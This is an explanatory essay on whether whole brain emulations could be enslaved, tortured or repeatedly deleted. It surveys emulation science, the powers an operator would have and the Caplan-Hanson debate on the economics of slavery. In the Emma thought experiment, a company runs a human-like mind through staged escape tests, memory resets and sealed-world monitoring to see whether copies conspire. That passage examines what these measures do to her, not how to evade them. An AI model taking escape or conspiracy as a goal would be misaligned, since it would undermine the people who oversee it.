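# Could digital people be enslaved, tortured or repeatedly destroyed, and would such lives be worse than death?

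## What is a digital person, and what exactly is being asked?

A digital person is a human mind that runs as software. None exists today, but writers on the subject usually picture a whole brain emulation, a simulation of one particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce how it works. The person would live in a virtual environment and could talk to people outside it, much as people talk on a video call. Karnofsky, in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, calls such simulations of specific people "digital people", and the economist Robin Hanson calls them "ems", short for emulations.

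Digital people raise a moral problem because whoever runs the computer (the operator, from here on) would control their surroundings, the speed of their lives and whether those lives continue at all. No slave owner or torturer has ever had that much control over anyone. Could operators enslave digital people, torture them or repeatedly destroy them, and would such lives be worse than death? These are several different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

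### Scan, model, run

The standard description of the procedure comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop.

The first step in making a digital copy of a person is to scan the brain, a process that destroys it. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each section finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. In Karnofsky's first sketch, a woman called Alice is anaesthetised at a clinic, where surgeons remove and slice her brain. She (or somebody with her memories) wakes on a virtual mountainside without her back pain. Her friend spends most of their next video call asking whether she is dead.

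Software then builds a model from the stack of images. It traces each neuron, works out which neurons connect to which, and estimates the properties that govern how each one responds to its inputs. A computer runs the model by updating the state of every modelled neuron from moment to moment, while other programs simulate a body and surroundings for it to see and touch.

Sandberg and Bostrom stress that a mind could be run without anyone understanding it, given a complete list of parts and the local rules by which they affect each other. This assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which finer details don't affect how the larger system behaves. If there is no such level, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that the level would lie somewhere between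 networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside the cells. Nobody has settled the question since.

An emulation also differs from an imitation, because it reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none. A chatbot that mimics a dead relative is therefore not a digital person in the sense that matters here.

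Once a mind runs as software, its operator can do things to it that nobody can do to a body. He can make a copy, which is a second running instance started from the same stored mind. Both instances remember the same past but lead separate lives from then on. He can keep a backup, which is a stored state that is not running but could be started. He can also perform a rollback, which returns the mind to an earlier stored state, so the person loses everything since then. If he rolls someone back from Friday to Monday, she loses the days between, including anything she learned about him in that time.

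He can also pause her. When she resumed, she would notice only that the clock had jumped. He can change her speed too, so it helps to distinguish calendar time from subjective time, which is time as the digital person experiences it. At a thousand times normal speed, one calendar day holds about two years and nine months of experience. Slowing down can also be useful. Karnofsky imagines copies who finish a job and then retire to a community that runs very slowly, and therefore cheaply, where nobody notices the slowness because their neighbours are equally slow.

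Deletion means erasing one running copy of a digital person, whether or not others remain. Permanent death means losing every copy and backup, so that nobody can restore the person. The two always coincide for biological humans, but copying allows deletion without permanent death.

None of these operations requires understanding how the mind works, though rewriting someone's character would. Karnofsky notes that people might be able to simulate a brain while having little idea how to change its personality. So an operator could presumably copy, pause and roll back a digital person from the first day, but might wait a long time for finer control over what that person wants.

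### How far the science has come

No human emulation exists, and no laboratory is close to one. Work on much smaller brains has sped up a lot, though some claims about it call for caution.

The smallest of these brains belongs to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can record roughly half of those neurons at once, and that the best models reproduce a few behaviours, such as the worm's zigzag crawl. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can make its simulated worm move, but not yet learn or follow a chemical trail as a real one does. Sceptics complain that there is "still no convincing digital worm", a fair complaint that appears on the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website itself. Researchers have had the complete wiring diagram for forty years and still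 cannot fully emulate the worm, which suggests that the wiring is only part of what an emulation needs.

Recent headlines suggest more progress with fruit flies, whose brains hold roughly 140,000 neurons. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* how Philip Shiu and colleagues used a remarkably crude method in 2024 to turn a full map of a fly's brain into a working model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, and set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses and multiplying by a single constant that they found through trial and error. Even so, when they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons a fly needs to start feeding.

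In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had joined this model to a simulated fly body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the insect stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon called this the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. Several facts weaken the claim. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had released code for the brain model, which rests on the 2024 work, but not for the new part, the link between brain and body. The original scan left out the fly's body, so Eon could not trace the real motor neurons and instead connected brain signals to movement patterns that came with the body model. The simulated fly also cannot form long-term memories, according to Cuarto Poder's *Un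 experimento revolucionario*, because its connections never change. It therefore does not meet the plain-language definition in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, which requires an emulation to replicate how connections change over time.

On 3 September 2026, the research campus HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners published a better map, covering the whole central nervous system of a male fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it for Google in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that carries signals to and from the body. Within days, hobbyists had connected simulations of it to video games. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that one of them used two dopamine-releasing cells to signal damage taken in the shooting game Doom, to see whether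 the network would learn to play better. A Reddit user worried that people were now torturing a virtual fly.

Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The available data support his first claim. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits the strength and speed of each connection and the electrical behavior of each cell. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. His second claim may well be right too, but it depends on a view about consciousness as well as on the data.

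Mice are a much harder problem, with some 70 million neurons. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. In 2025 a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer to run a model of the entire mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it models mouse cortex in general and doesn't reproduce any particular mouse's mind.

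The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. When the team released the map, experts had checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a whole human brain within ten years, at current speeds, would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, but their builders inferred the wiring statistically from medical scans. One, with 86 billion neurons, runs at least 65 times slower than real time. A harder obstacle is recording every neuron in a living human brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues call permanently out of reach. Anyone who wants to emulate a human will therefore have to infer what the cells do from how they look under a microscope and which molecules they contain, and nobody knows how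 to do that yet.

Forecasts put a human brain emulation a few decades off, a reasonable guess by people who know the work and would like it to succeed. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, finds it plausible in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, that his readers will live to see one. He cites the falling cost of mapping a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a map to take up to 17 years and billions of dollars in proofreading alone, while Schons now thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million. That would rely partly on a method of colour-coding neurons that his own report lists as unproven at scale. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, also writes "likely a few decades away" in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, but its forecast is hardly independent because one of its scientists co-wrote the 2025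 report.

### Three treatments and four questions

The question covers three treatments, which an operator could combine. In forced servitude, the operator makes a digital person work and leaves them no way to refuse or quit. This takes away their freedom, whether or not they suffer. In torture, the operator deliberately inflicts severe pain or terror, possibly for a great deal of subjective time. In repeated running and deletion, the operator starts a copy of a stored mind, uses it for an hour or a week, erases it and starts another from the same stored mind, perhaps thousands of times. A copy that exists for one afternoon may have had a pleasant afternoon, in which case any objection must concern the ending or the purpose for which the copy was made.

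Karnofsky's second sketch describes a mild case of a copy being run and then deleted. You have a deadline, so you order a temporary copy of yourself and go to bed. You wake in a hotel room as the copy, to a video call from the original. You are to write half a report, have a good dinner and go to sleep, while the original carries on with your life. When you object, the original points out that you both signed up for this. If you refuse to work, the day ends the same way but without the dinner. The company in the sketch eventually relents and offers slow retirement, or a permanent life as a sort of twin. Without those offers and the prior agreement, the sketch would describe the case that worries people.

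We can ask four questions about each treatment. The first is whether it is possible, meaning that control of the computer would give someone the power to do it. The second is whether it is likely, given what operators would want and what might stop them. "Could this happen?" can mean either, and the answers may differ a lot. For example, a locksmith could burgle most of the houses in his town, but hardly any locksmiths do. The third question is whether the treatment wrongs the digital person. The fourth is whether the person's life is worse for them than death, meaning, roughly, that the rest of it would be worse for them than dying now.

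People most easily confuse those last two. Suppose a firm gets hold of the stored mind of an accountant and starts a copy without asking her. The copy keeps the firm's books ten hours a day for no pay, and she cannot leave. The work is dull but painless. In the evenings she reads, plays chess with the other copies and argues with them about how they might get out. The firm has enslaved her, which is about the gravest wrong anyone can do to a worker, but she would not necessarily be better off deleted. She has friends and things she wants to see happen, so she could sensibly decline if somebody offered to erase her tonight as a kindness. Her reasons for living do not excuse the firm. Someone who thinks slavery degrades every slave's life so much that it is not worth continuing would have to argue this from what her days are worth to her, not just from how gravely she has been wronged.

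A digital person's life could also be worse than death even though no one has wronged anyone. For example, a scan might go wrong despite every reasonable precaution, and the person might wake in agony that nobody intended and nobody can relieve.

All of this assumes that somebody is there to be harmed. In Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme, an emulation counts as an "individual brain emulation" if its activity matches that of one particular brain. Whether it also has experiences, and whether it continues the original person, are further criteria that they listed but did not examine. The rest of the argument assumes that digital people are conscious and feel pain as we do, until that assumption is itself examined.

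## What could someone who controls the computer do to a digital person?

A digital person would depend on her operator at least as much as a newborn depends on its parents, but with an adult's mind. We accept a newborn's dependence partly because it ends, whereas hers would last for as long as she ran. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) uses a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. You are vulnerable to someone if you need something in order to flourish, you can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Vulnerability comes in degrees. You are less vulnerable if five rival shops sell you food than if one does, and less vulnerable again if the shopkeeper has to answer to a court. A digital person with a single unsupervised operator is at the most vulnerable end of the scale, because he supplies everything she needs, including the computation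 that keeps her conscious.

Chomanski compares a digital person's position to having an indestructible device hidden in your body. Whoever holds the remote control can change your mood, intelligence or personality, or kill you by pressing a button. Adults who board a plane also put their lives in other people's hands, but they choose to, and the flight ends. An emulation cannot agree to its dependence beforehand, because it does not exist until someone makes it. A woman who volunteers to have her own brain scanned may be an exception, though she might never be able to back out. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival, mentions the worry that a person's mind would run on a system whose controller does not have that person's interests at heart.

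### Control over her surroundings

An emulated brain needs something to see, hear and move. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how good its simulated body would have to be. One view is that a brain needs something close to its old body just to stay stable, and that a generic one could make the person lose skills she had learned. The other is that the brain would adapt to any body that gave it a working loop of sensation and movement. Either way, the operator controls what she senses and how she moves, so he can imprison her in a simulated world with no way out. She would notice a crude simulation at once, but in a good one she might notice nothing until she tried to drive past the edge of town. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, compare this to locking up innocent people, which is wrong however much freedom they have inside the prison.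 The operator can also deprive her of all sensation, including the sense of having a body.

He can also watch her constantly without her being able to tell. He could record what every modelled neuron did, though at first he might be no better at reading her thoughts from that record than a brain surgeon is today. Even without understanding the record, he can start a copy of her, try a lie or a threat on it, and repeat this with fresh copies until something works. Unlike a human prisoner, a fresh copy would not remember his earlier attempts. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that exact copies would allow this sort of experiment, and that an attack perfected on one copy could then work on all of them.

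Because the operator controls what she sees, he can also lie to her about where she is. He might tell her that she is at home, or that he released her last week. If the simulation is good enough, she will find nothing that contradicts him, because he controls the result of every check she makes. A kidnapper or a con man has to keep his victim away from anyone who knows the truth, but an operator could script everyone she meets. She might spend years writing to a husband who never receives the letters. Bradley and Saad point out that someone so thoroughly deceived gets little good from knowledge or relationships, and that many of her wishes cannot come true because they rest on false assumptions. It may even suit the operator if she half suspects him, because she may then pass up a real chance to escape for fear that it is a test.

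The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, call these "godlike powers" and conclude that whoever holds them has the obligations of a god.

### Control over her mind

The simplest way to erase her memory is a rollback. She would notice only that the date was later than she expected, and only if the operator let her see it. The nearest human abuse is drugging someone so that she won't remember an assault. A drugged victim may still have injuries or a fear she can't explain, but a rollback leaves no trace in the victim. She can't complain about abuse or learn from a failed escape, because she doesn't know it happened. Removing one memory without affecting those around it would be much harder, because the operator would have to know how her brain stores it.

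Editing her beliefs and wishes would take the same sort of knowledge. Bostrom and Shulman expect that operators could one day reprogram a digital mind's goals directly. They also warn that people who alter their own motives may make a mistake they no longer want to undo. Someone whose motives were altered by another person may not want to undo the change either. To her, the edit might feel just like changing her mind. Cults and totalitarian states have tried to change people this way through argument, exhaustion and fear, and some of their victims recover. An operator who can't edit a mind could instead start many copies in different conditions and keep whichever turns out most compliant. Bostrom and Shulman fear that copies of one unusually compliant person could become an "enormous exploited underclass", even if she had given informed consent.

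An operator could also punish a digital person for what she thinks. In Bradley and Saad's story of an emulation called Emma, her trainers induce stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. This resembles the aversion therapy in which doctors paired a patient's desires with electric shocks or nausea. But a patient or a prisoner can usually keep his opinions by lying about them. Lying wouldn't protect a digital person whose operator could recognise the thought itself. She might feel dread whenever she considered leaving, and conclude that she didn't want to leave.

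### Control over her time, her copies and her death

If the operator sped her up along with her virtual world, she might notice only when she spoke to someone outside. At a thousand times normal speed, a ten-second sentence from that person would take her almost three hours to hear. The nearest human abuse is a long prison sentence, but this one would take hardly any of the jailer's time. An operator who went out for an hour's lunch could leave her alone for nearly six weeks. In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of *Black Mirror*, a technician forces a woman's digital copy to submit by making her spend six months in an empty room, which takes seconds for him. Slowing her down would be more like exile, because her friends outside would grow old while she experienced only a short time. That is one reason to ask whether emulations should have a right to live in real time, a question raised in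 Gizmodo.

He can also run many copies of her at once, and each would assume she was the only one unless somebody told her otherwise. With one stored mind, he can have as many workers or victims as his hardware can run, whereas slave traders had to capture each person individually. Freeing one copy would not free the others. He may also have stolen the file. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, notes that an emulation could not detect illicit copying. The original might be living happily at home while a stranger tortured a copy who remembered her childhood. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

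Finally, the operator can stop a digital person from dying. Prison authorities have force-fed hunger strikers for the same purpose, but they could only postpone death. A digital person's body is part of the simulation, so the operator can restart her whatever happens to it, and she might not find this out until she wanted to die. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might "have existences not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes. Someone in both conditions could not ask for her life to end.

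### Emma

Bradley and Saad's story combines most of these powers. In their paper on AI safety, they ask whether a company could make a human-like mind safe and useful without wronging it.

In 2080 a company called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts out as roughly an average of their brains, so she is not an emulation of any particular person, though her mind ends up much like ours. For the equivalent of several million years, her processing is too disordered for it to make much sense to say she has beliefs or desires. She then spends another million or so in something like dreaming or psychosis. When she begins to think coherently, the company starts testing her.

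The company stages escapes for her and offers her fake chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It also tests her loyalty by putting her through betrayal and bereavement. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and recently had a nice holiday, so it gives her that belief. Her performance drops if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset, so the company keeps rolling her back.

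This stage takes about 10 million subjective years, but just under two calendar years. OpenMind then lets customers use Emma through a monitored interface, while it puts many copies of her into sealed virtual worlds to see whether they will conspire. That testing takes about 10 billion subjective years, roughly as much experience as everyone on Earth combined has in a little over a year. Emma then goes on general sale, with special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

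Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this story:

1. creation, for the company's purposes and in the knowledge of what it will do to her
2. destruction of many earlier Emmas
3. infliction of suffering, and exposure to more of it from her buyers
4. deception
5. brainwashing
6. surveillance, of her thoughts as well as her behaviour
7. exploitation, since she never freely agreed to the work and gets no pay
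8. confinement
9. stunting, which means limiting her abilities for reasons that do not benefit her
10. disenfranchisement, since she has no vote, no property and no say in the rules she lives under

Emma's story is a thought experiment with made-up numbers. Bradley and Saad do not claim that her treatment is typical or likely, and they allow that companies might delete most emulations too early for them to suffer everything she does. The story is useful because nobody at OpenMind needs to be cruel for Emma to suffer. The engineers want a safe product that people will pay for, and that alone gives them a reason to use nearly every power they have over her.

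OpenMind could try to treat her better, but the obvious improvements would not help much. If it saved backups of the Emmas it now destroys, it would create even more of them, and it would still need a guarantee that nobody would later destroy the backups. Disabling her capacity for pain would probably impair her in other ways, and OpenMind's incentive is only to stop her from appearing to suffer. It could train her to consent, but she could not have consented to that training. Wages would be better than nothing, as they would be for a slave, but she still could not look for another job.

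The company might also give her enough pleasure to outweigh the harm, which Schwitzgebel calls hedonic offsetting. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), the later version of the paper, quotes his reply that you can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. Giving one Emma pleasure also does nothing for another Emma whom the company created, frightened as a test and deleted.

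This is a strong case that OpenMind wrongs Emma, but it doesn't show that she would be better off dead. In 2024 Bradley and Saad doubted that her life was good for her on balance, though the later version of their reply doesn't rely on that doubt. They also observe that the company's most promising excuse for destroying so many Emmas is that its other treatment of them had made survival worse than being destroyed. To use this excuse, the company would have to admit to that treatment.

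### Forms of annihilation

For a biological human, death is a single event. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always irreversibly ends a person's experience and identity. Emulations could have what he calls "partial deaths", which lack some of these features. An operator could destroy a digital person, or part of her, in at least five ways.

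| Form | What the operator does | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of one copy among many | Erases one running instance | The other copies, who lack whatever only she had lived through |
| Rollback | Returns her to an earlier stored state | An earlier version of her, without the time since |
| Indefinite suspension | Stops her and sets no date for restarting | A complete stored mind that experiences nothing |
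| Overwriting | Changes her values until few of them remain | A conscious person with her name and perhaps her memories |
| Permanent death | Erases every copy and backup | Nothing that anyone could restart |

If an operator deletes the person who is running on Friday and starts Monday's backup in her place, he has done the same thing as rolling her back to Monday. Whether this kills her or gives her severe amnesia depends on what makes someone the same person over time, not on whether we call it a deletion or a rollback.

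A suspended person would have no clear date of death, because somebody might restart her as long as the file survives. Families of people whom regimes have "disappeared" live with a somewhat similar uncertainty. Suspension might also be the best that a well-meaning operator could offer. Sandberg expects that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to care for. It might be unethical for researchers to switch them off, and he is unsure whether it would be right to store them while somebody tried to make a better version.

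Overwriting a digital person has no obvious moment of death either. An operator might change a woman's politics one year and her feelings about her children the next. She could plausibly survive each change, as people survive conversions and divorces. Twenty years later, somebody with her name might sincerely say that she felt fine while despising everything the original woman cared about. One way to judge how much of her had been lost would be to start a backup from before the changes and ask her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar check, in which earlier saved states of a mind could veto later modifications.

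Sandberg also raises the case of an emulation who volunteers for a painful, even lethal experiment, knowing that the suffering copy will be deleted and a backup restored. The backup wakes up unhurt, having served science, but the copy who went through the experiment also remembers volunteering and gets only pain and deletion. Current views on self-experimentation would rule this out, though he notes that ideas about acceptable suffering and risk have changed before.

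### How suffering could exceed anything in biology

The simplest way for an operator to cause more suffering than any human ever has is to run more people. Raising an adult takes about twenty years, but an operator can copy a digital person as many times as the computer has room for. If digital people became cheap, they could outnumber biological people so heavily that mistreating a small fraction of them would cause more suffering than there has been in all of history. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, other things being equal. Philosophers dispute this for identical runs, but that doubt doesn't apply to copies who have had different experiences.

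Running digital people faster could multiply the total amount they experience. Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* cites Robin Hanson's figures that electronic circuits can signal millions of times faster than neurons. At such speeds, an emulation could conceivably live through many lifetimes in a few hours. Even at a thousand times normal speed, a thousand copies would together have about 2,700 years of experience in one calendar day. Hardware limits the total, though, because running one person twice as fast takes roughly as much computation as running two people at normal speed. The first emulations might run slower than real time, as today's largest brain simulations do.

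Mogensen doubts that running a digital mind faster would make its pain worse in the way people assume. A longer pain is worse than a shorter one, and most people's intuition is to measure its length by how long it feels rather than by the clock. But believing that a pain lasted longer does not make it worse, so if felt time matters, it must be because of something in the experience itself. One theory is that time feels slow when our thoughts move quickly compared with events around us. For example, a driver whose steering had failed at 60 miles per hour recalled a few seconds that seemed like five minutes. Mogensen sees no reason why thinking quickly relative to outside events should make a pain worse. He reaches the same conclusion about a second theory, which explains felt time by how finely we perceive events.

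This is a good reason not to count the driver's few seconds as five minutes of pain. It is less convincing for a digital person whose whole world has sped up with her, because her thoughts wouldn't race ahead of anything and time need not feel slow to her. Yet at a thousand times normal speed, she would go through 24 hours of pain in 86 seconds, and it is hard to believe that this would harm her no more than 86 seconds of the same pain would harm us. Mogensen rejects one popular argument based on digital reproductions of experience, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to explain what felt time is and why it should matter. That challenge is fair, and it makes it less certain than it sounds that she could serve a thousand-year sentence in an afternoon, though an operator could avoid the problem by running her at normal speed for a thousand years.

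Digital people might also suffer in ways that no biological creature can. Bradley and Saad call these "alien harms" and draw an analogy with bats, whose senses probably give them experiences we can't imagine. A faithful emulation of a human brain should suffer only as humans do, but an operator who altered the mind or botched the scan could put it into states that no human brain has been in, as OpenMind does to Emma for millions of subjective years. We have little reason to think that the pains we know are the worst possible. If they aren't, one short-lived mind could suffer something worse than anybody has yet. This kind of harm is much more speculative than the harm from running more copies, and Bradley and Saad acknowledge that there might also be alien benefits.

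### Would torture destroy its victim?

Nobody can torture a human being for ever, because the body or mind eventually fails. A simulated body need not fail, but the mind still might, because a faithful emulation would reproduce whatever makes people go numb, dissociate or lose their reason under prolonged pain. Bradley and Saad, following Hanson, assume that an emulated mind ages even though its hardware does not, and they put the limit for useful work at a hundred subjective years. A mind in constant agony would presumably break down much sooner, though nobody knows how long it would take.

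So it may be impossible to torture the same person without interruption for a thousand years. By the end, there might be nobody left who knew her own name or understood that she was a prisoner. That would be little comfort, since a creature without memory or reason can still be in pain. But a torturer who wanted revenge would no longer be hurting anyone who knew why she was being punished.

Resetting her would remove this limit. The operator could save her state before he began and restore it whenever her mind started to fail. Each reset would also erase her memory of what he had done and any despair that had built up. If he reset her every night for a century, she would experience each of about 36,500 days of torture as the first. The resets could change how much the torture hurt, because, as Mogensen notes, felt pain depends partly on attention and on what the person expects to come next.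 She would start each round without dreading it, unless the operator told her what was coming.

To repair the damage and leave the memories, he would have to edit her mind instead of restoring it. Bradley and Saad point out how hard it would be to block one mental state without changing the rest of a person's psychology. They have in mind a company trying to prevent pain, but a torturer trying to prevent numbness would face the same difficulty. If he succeeded, his victim would remember every year of torture and be unable to break down, which has never been true of a human torturer's victim. If he restored her instead, she would have suffered for only a day as far as she knew, and whether she had really suffered for a century would depend on whether pain still counts once nobody remembers it.

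## Would anyone have a reason to do this, and what could stop them?

The most obvious reason to mistreat digital people is money. A firm with a digital copy of one good accountant could run ten thousand of her for the price of the hardware and electricity. In June and July 2016, the economists and colleagues Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued on their blogs about whether firms would pay such workers or enslave them. Hanson had written *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy that runs mostly on emulations, and Caplan thought its account of their lives was far too optimistic.

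### Would slavery pay?

Hanson expects firms to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humans. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who have little life outside work and never complain. A month later Caplan set out his argument in five steps:

1. Most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. Our sympathy evolved to help humans cooperate with each other, and it extends only weakly to anything else.
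2. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what situation the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of the options.
3. Those barriers aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that an owner doesn't know how much each of them can do.
4. Copying removes that ignorance. An employer can start a few dozen copies, tell them that their lives depend on the result, and see what they achieve. Every later copy must then do as well or suffer for it.
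5. Owners would have no reason to relax their control later. Kindness would cost more as the emulation economy grew, and workers bred for docility wouldn't organise a revolt.

He concluded that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect, with little human personality.

The third step is the least obvious. In an earlier exchange on Econlib, Caplan explained how an owner's ignorance protects slaves. An owner who threatens to execute everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile will have to kill nine-tenths of his workforce. Owners who couldn't tell what each slave could do therefore often added rewards, such as cash or better treatment, to their threats. An owner of copies would know what they could do, so he could set a quota that every copy could meet and would seldom have to carry out his threat.

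The prospect doesn't trouble Caplan, because he thinks emulations would not be conscious and would feel no more than paper feels in a shredder. But his forecast could hold even if he is wrong about that, as long as most people agree with him. They would then be terrorising conscious workers without feeling guilty. Hanson took him to mean that we would treat emulations about as harshly as we treat other mammals. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan replied that he expects worse, closer to how we treat characters in a video game. That seems too confident, because at least one person has already worried about a simulated fly playing Doom, and an emulation could evoke more sympathy than a fly, for example by ringing her mother.

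Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery*, after a quick review of what economists have written about it. He treats slavery as owning three rights: control over a person's pain, actions and income. An owner can use these rights in several ways. Under "full control" he dictates what the slave does and hurts her if she disobeys, as on a galley or a cotton plantation. Under "mixed control" he leaves the details to her, seldom hurts her and lets her keep some of what she earns. He can also treat her as a debtor, who owes him a fixed sum or a share of her income but mostly chooses her own job and home. Or he can sell the rights back to her or her friends, as kidnappers do.

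Full control suits simple work that an overseer can watch. Hanson accepts that the threat of pain probably raised output on plantations, even though it made the slaves' lives worse. Full control suits jobs that need judgement or initiative much less well, because a resentful worker can do them badly without anyone noticing. Hanson expects most emulations to have jobs of this kind, so an owner would do about as well by collecting a debt, which doesn't require slavery.

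Hanson also answers Caplan's first two steps. The first scans would destroy the brain, and Hanson expects the first people scanned to be successful volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, either these people see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them for their brains. This is a good point about the first generation, but it is less reassuring about much later ones, because a volunteer has no bargaining power once her brain is gone and the file has a new owner. Hanson concedes that attitudes to slavery might change, and that if the law allowed slavery, an owner with even one productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy with copies of her.

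The two men disagreed just as sharply about docility. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and he asks Caplan to name any who are. Caplan had checked 23 quotations from randomly chosen pages of Hanson's book and pronounced him 80% wrong. Hanson counted 12 real disagreements among 19 usable verdicts, and traced half of them to Caplan's belief that emulations would be robot-like.

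Caplan thought owners would want docile slaves because docility saves the expense of frightening them, which is why slaveholders used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers". Hanson replied in an addition to *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would be worth that much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, in which case firms with free workers would have the advantage. Those firms would also have the advantage if owners avoided rebellion by choosing extremely docile people, because the owners would be giving up creativity and initiative.

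Some of Hanson's history is wrong. He put slaves at about 10% of the population in the American South, but the economic historian Bradley Hansen pointed out in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that the share ran from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson also suggested that poor credit markets might explain why southern owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors. Hansen objected that historians have shown those markets were well developed. He didn't apply this to emulations, but it is relevant to them. If southern owners could have switched to debt and chose not to, full control was probably more profitable on plantations, which is the explanation Hanson preferred. So debt is a good substitute for slavery only in some kinds of work.

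Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether terror can make people think well. Hanson says that research on motivating workers finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine physical jobs. Caplan replies that this research studied people who were free to quit. He cites the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists worked under threat of death and quickly built Stalin a bomb. This example shows that frightened people can do brilliant work, but not that fear improved it. The Americans who built the first bomb didn't work under that threat, and the Soviet team had the help of stolen American designs.

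Caplan's fourth step is also weaker than it looks. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that an owner can know what a worker is capable of only if the tasks stay much the same for a long time. Knowing this is harder with fast emulations, because a human owner who checked on them once a day might see them only once every three or four of their years. He could appoint emulations as overseers, and McCluskey expects them to sympathise with the workers. But Caplan notes that plantation owners chose overseers for their lack of sympathy. An owner of emulations would need to find only one such overseer, since he could copy him.

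A commenter on Hanson's post gives a better reason for hope. Because firms could copy workers cheaply, competition might push wages down until they barely covered the cost of the hardware. An owner would then save almost nothing by enslaving someone he could hire, and guarding her might cost more than he saved. This argument holds only if slaves produce no more than free workers, and Caplan claims they would produce more.

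Caplan's argument works only if people feel little sympathy for emulations, the law follows their feelings, owners can measure complicated work, and either terror or extreme docility makes workers more productive. Hanson assumes less, but he argues only that most emulations wouldn't be slaves, and he thinks full control would probably be efficient in some jobs. If 1% of ten billion digital people had those jobs, there would be 100 million slaves. Hanson estimates that 0.3% of the world's population is enslaved today, or about 25 million people.

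A buyer of labour might also prefer workers who don't suffer or object. One of Caplan's readers asked why firms wouldn't just copy people who enjoy servitude. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be easier to get important work done without suffering if digital minds do it rather than humans or animals. Another reader, Mark Bahner, doubted that firms would want emulations. He argued that a company would buy a self-driving car rather than a simulated chauffeur who has moods. These points make it less likely that commerce would produce torture on a vast scale, but they don't show that a contented slave isn't wronged. The first operators would also be able to copy brains but not redesign them, so their workers could still feel pain.

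### Motives other than profit

Some operators would need digital people who can suffer. A researcher studying panic, for example, needs a subject who panics. Other researchers might cause suffering without knowing it. Chomanski says several philosophers worry that people who build conscious minds may be unable to tell when those minds are conscious or what they feel. One of these philosophers, Thomas Metzinger, would ban the research outright.

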